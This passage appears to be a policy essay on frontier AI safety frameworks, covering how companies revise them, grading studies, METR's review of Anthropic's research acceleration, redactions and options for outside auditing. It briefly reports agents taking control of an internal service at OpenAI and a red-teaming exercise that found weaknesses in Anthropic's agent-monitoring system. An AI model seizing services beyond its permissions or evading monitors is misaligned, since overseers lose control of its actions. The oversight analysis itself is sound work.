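On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. According to Constantin, the company said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Anthropic put six versions of its policy into effect in the 16 months between OpenAI's two announcements. Frequent small revisions are harder to follow, but they make it less likely that a company will find its whole framework out of date during an emergency.

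The rewrite took time. In September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and in November it described many of them in a separate document. By then it had released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, 16 days after saying that its existing framework no longer fitted. During a rewrite, a company should state which old rules remain in force and list any temporary rules in one place.

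Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without a press release. The update added the tracked capability levels and a governance section, so the lack of publicity probably did little harm. It would matter much more if the company weakened a threshold, because few people regularly compare old and new versions of a long document.

### A procedure for changing the rules

A framework could include these rules about its own revision:

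1. **Scheduled reviews.** The company reviews the whole document every six months. The yearly review that the law requires is too slow when time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.
2. **Triggered reviews.** A review also begins within two weeks of a serious incident, a crossed threshold, or the discovery that a test has become too easy.
3. **A marked-up comparison.** The company publishes every addition and deletion. If it rewrites the whole document, it publishes a table of what happened to each old commitment.
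4. **Reasons and a label.** For each change, the company gives its reasons and says whether the change is stronger, weaker or only clearer. If the new wording settles a doubt in the company's favour, the change counts as weaker.
5. **Separate approval.** The people who propose a change can't approve it. A body without a financial stake in the company must agree to anything weaker, and must check the labels.
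6. **Notice.** Stronger rules can take effect at once. Weaker ones take effect 60 days after publication.
7. **No changes during an assessment.** The company judges a model by the thresholds in force when its assessment began. If it has since changed them, it publishes the result under both versions.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. But the Trust can't veto a change that weakens a rule, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The state laws let a developer publish a changed framework up to 30 days after the change.

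Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but for version 3.0, the biggest change, it provides only an explanatory post. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so the third rule requires a table instead.

A company need not follow a harmful rule throughout the 60-day notice period. In an emergency, the approving body could suspend the rule for 30 days and announce this the same day. Otherwise, 60 days of public argument is a modest addition to a process that can take a year, as Karnofsky's work on version 3.0 did.

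The seventh rule matters because a change made in good faith can still look suspicious. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, because it could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its framework. The rewrite had been under way long before Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so the timing was probably a coincidence, but outsiders had no way to confirm this.

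### Applying the procedure to one change

The threshold that replaced it, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, has changed twice. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that "doubling" meant twice as much progress, not twice as much output from each researcher. Doubling progress is usually harder, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results. Anthropic said at the time that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, though it wrote in its changelog that the work on this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

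The July wording excludes cases like the chip shortage, in which AI tools only bring progress back to its old pace. That may be sensible, but it rules out situations that might have counted under the April wording. Under the fourth rule, the change therefore counts as a weakening, although it also makes the wording clearer.

Mowshowitz discusses the thresholds' change from simple statements to more detailed ones in *Anthropic Risk Report*, under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". Anthropic disclosed the changes in a section near the beginning of its August risk report, which is a good practice for other companies to copy.

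The timing was poor, though. The July wording took effect on the 8th, and Anthropic then assessed the models it had on the 15th. METR later reviewed the assessment and agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Under the procedure above, the Trust would have had to approve the new wording, which could not have taken effect before 6 September, so Anthropic would have judged the July models by the April wording. It could have added a second verdict under the new wording to show readers whether the revision changed the result.

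## Judging a framework from outside

An outsider can ask whether a framework would protect people if the company followed it, and whether the company does follow it. The published text shows how good the plan is, but it gives little evidence about whether the company follows it. A company could publish an excellent framework and skip half the tests, or publish a few vague pages and test its models carefully in private.

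### Scoring the text

METR's list of nine elements shows whether a framework covers a subject, and scoring studies try to grade how well it does so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and all 12 scored low. They derived the criteria from risk management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, because people may expect the same assurance from AI companies.

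These scores are consistent with METR's finding that six companies have all nine elements. A promise to halt development "if safeguards are inadequate" would count as a halting condition in METR's table, but a grader would also ask who judges the safeguards, by what standard, and what ends the halt.

A total score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose a framework earns 70% for safeguards and 10% for governance. It scores 40% if the two count equally, but 25% if governance counts for three quarters of the total. Readers should look at the marks for individual criteria before they compare companies' totals.

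Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed an earlier method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published frameworks that met their definition. Their rubric grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, which cover whether the rules would reduce risk, whether the company is likely to comply and whether outsiders can check. Most readers want to know about compliance, but it is much harder to grade from a document.

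Another method is to survey the companies. For its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked them about matters such as their whistleblowing policies. A survey can uncover good practices that a framework leaves out, but it relies on the company's own answers. The institute's summer 2026 index was still critical and found that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

### What a low score means

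A company with a low score would probably object that the graders hold it to the standards of industries with decades of accident records. That is fair for any criterion that asks for a precise yearly probability of catastrophe, since nobody can calculate one reliably. It doesn't excuse leaving out of a framework who can stop a release, because including that requires no data.

The company could also say that it does more than it publishes. That may well be true, and a low score doesn't show that its models are dangerous or its staff careless. But outsiders can't rely on a practice they don't know about, and the company can drop it without telling anyone.

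High scores deserve at least as much suspicion. A company can raise its score by adding paragraphs to its framework, and it has more reason to do so as customers and legislators start to use the ratings. Anthropic's old promise to pause would presumably have scored well for its halting condition, but the company withdrew it before having to act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their commitments in the past two years.

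### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders need access to a company to check what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that they lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is one of the most thorough attempts so far to provide a reliable check.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it also received forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

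METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had been improving faster since October 2025 than between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
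| The same models, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including confidential evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR said that most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well. So the benchmark alone can't establish a doubling, and the overall judgement depends heavily on evidence the public can't see.

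When unreleased models are included, the data don't fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that pattern. Anyone who judges a developer's pace by its launches is therefore working from incomplete data.

METR also estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower. It covered well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work.

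In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra shows roughly how this could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. AI mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is only one source of progress, so that search might have to go two to three times as fast to double the total. The search depends on both people's work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner. The assumptions are crude, but outsiders can do this kind of check without confidential data.

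### What the August report left out

METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold for AI research, and it could compare the public August risk report with a private version. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

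The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But the threshold was a doubling, and the public report omitted the statement that Anthropic might have reached it. Nobody could have discovered this from the framework or the public report, which is a strong reason to let outside reviewers read the internal version.

### The redactions

Anthropic could redact non-public information without METR's consent. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it still concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

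Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second concern is also a serious safety argument, because helping other laboratories go faster would intensify the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But a company could use the same argument to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell which reason is behind a redaction.

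METR's other reviews suggest that the problem grows with access, because reviewers who look deeper find more that is worth keeping secret. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from cases noted in the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report.

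### What outside review needs

Reviewers need a claim that evidence could prove wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing before companies make standardised claims that could be audited, and before there are settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

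Outside reviews also need a scope that the company can't change halfway. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the agreement should have required it to publish that reason. A company that promises to put safety first should expect people to ask how much of its computing power it uses for safety.

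Someone outside the company should judge the redactions. A second reviewer, bound by the same secrecy, could read the redacted and unredacted versions and publish one sentence on each removal, saying whether it protected a real secret and whether it changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's stronger proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would get the evidence to elected officials, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

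An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would help with conflicts over job offers, but only a legal right of access would remove the fear of losing access.

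Reviewers also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole a key it had for using public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets needs security nearly as strong as theirs.

The last difficulty is that outside reviews can be slow. Anthropic's August report covered models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's review of the automated research section came out 16 weeks later. The time horizons METR measures for AI models double in about that time. A review that slow can improve the next report but comes too late to inform a decision about the models it covers.

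Some checks are quicker. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later each had one person do the same at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, so exercises like this should include a return visit to check the repairs.

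### Who should do the checking

In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. That is a good standard, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and can require some redactions.

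ARI (2026) proposes that the US government set binding standards for each developer's framework and send examiners to check that the developer meets them. Accredited private verifiers would help only later, once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies. In ARI's hypothetical example, examiners work inside a developer permanently and learn about a new model months before it is ready. The developer notifies the government 45 days before internal deployment, and a separate federal team then tests the model. The team's members specialise in one kind of risk and test for it at every covered developer.

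Microsoft proposed in December that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release, alongside the company's own tests and independent assessments. Under the proposal, government testing would build on standards that industry already uses, and governments would keep the final say.

| Kind of check | Independence | Access | Speed | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
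| A reviewer the company invites to read its report | Weak if the company can veto publication | The report | Two or three months in METR's recent cases | Often the whole review |
| An independent evaluator inside the company | Better, but the company can withdraw access | Wide, though the company can refuse requests | Months for a full study, weeks for an attack on one safeguard | Conclusions, with much of the evidence removed |
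| A government institute working by agreement | No shares or fees at stake, but governments may favour national companies | Whatever the developer agrees to | Often limited by the release date | Results the institute can safely publish |
| Resident government examiners | Strong legal position, with a risk of growing too close to the staff | Continuous | Immediate | Possibly very little |
| Mandatory government testing | Strong, if the testers have enough expertise | The model, before release | Can hold up a launch | Depends on the law |

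Mandatory testing and resident examination solve different problems. A government laboratory might pass a harmless model from a company that ignores its own framework, because it tests only the model. Its tests would also come too late for a breach like OpenAI's in July, which happened before release. Resident examiners could have asked why the cyber tests resumed two days after agents took control of an internal service.

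Resident examiners are therefore the best of these options for checking whether a company follows its framework, with ARI's separate testing team as a guard against examiners becoming too comfortable with the company. The examiners would need the power to publish at least a yearly verdict, or the public would again have to trust people whose evidence it can't see. Until a law creates resident examiners, embedded evaluators are the closest substitute. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

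### Questions to put to any framework

The table applies eleven questions to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, one of the more detailed frameworks. Readers can answer most of the first eight from the published text, but the last three require evidence of what the company has done. Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because exact thresholds achieve little if crossing one doesn't require the company to act.

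| Question | Answer for Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Which severe harms does it leave out? | Most cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and manipulation. |
| Would two people with the same evidence agree that a model had crossed a threshold? | Not always. The policy defines a doubling of progress carefully, but informed readers still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. |
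| What happens when staff can't tell? | It depends on the risk. "Plausible" sabotage is enough to require a safety argument, but the AI research threshold applies only once Anthropic decides that it has met it. |
| How often does the company reassess the risk? | Every three to six months. In six months, time horizons roughly triple. |
| Does it cover models before release? | Partly. Risk reports must include unreleased models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones, or that do large-scale research without human direction. |
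| Does a missing safeguard stop the work? | Rarely. The promise to delay development applies only while Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. |
| Who can overrule the leadership? | The board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews but can't stop a release. |
| How easily can the company weaken the rules? | Fairly easily. The board must approve a change after consulting the Trust, but there is no notice period. |
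| Can outside reviewers publish what they find? | Their conclusions, yes. In November Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. |
| Do its public statements match its internal ones? | Not fully. The August report left out Anthropic's view that it might already have passed a doubling. |
| Has the company accepted a serious cost for safety? | Yes, when it paused general releases of new advanced models in November. But the policy probably didn't require this, and Anthropic had dropped its broader promise to pause in February. |
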